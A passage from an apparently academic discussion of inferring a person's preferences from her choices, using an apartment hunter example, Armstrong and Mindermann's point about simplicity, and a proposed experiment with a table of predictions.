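- She ranks A highest and takes what she ranks highest.
- She ranks A lowest and takes what she ranks lowest.
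- She has no preference between apartments and takes A out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to rule out the last two, even though they seem absurd. Explanations in which she is perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or entirely without aims are about as simple as any explanation of the same behaviour can be. A realistic account, in which she has ordinary desires and human biases, is likely to be more complicated.

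We can infer preferences from choices once we add assumptions about how people pursue their aims. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that noise doesn't favour either side. Bernheim and Rangel assume that people usually choose what serves them when they understand their options. We can also assume that people don't want to lose money for nothing, or that they tend to recognize their mistakes when someone points them out. These assumptions are plausible, and people rely on them every day to understand each other, but the choices don't establish them.

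With such assumptions, an experiment could compare the four explanations directly. The apartment hunter would choose between A and C and also match them, and would repeat both tasks a week later. The experimenter would then cut A's rent slightly and finally show her all her answers. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When she repeats the tasks | When A's rent falls slightly | When she sees her answers |
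|---|---|---|---|
| Noise near a tie | Answers vary within each task | She chooses A noticeably more often | She regards the variation as accidental |
| Error | Answers follow the task | The biased task may still favour C | She withdraws one answer |
| Changed desires | Old answers return only if her old desires do | The effect depends on her new desires | She says that she now wants something different |
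| Several permitted rankings | Answers may follow the task | Either answer may survive | She stands by both |

The last column matters most for telling whether she made a mistake or her desires permit several rankings, but it helps only if she can recognize a mistake. If she can't, she may stand by a mistaken answer, as the self-torturer might, and no record of her choices, however long, would show the mistake.
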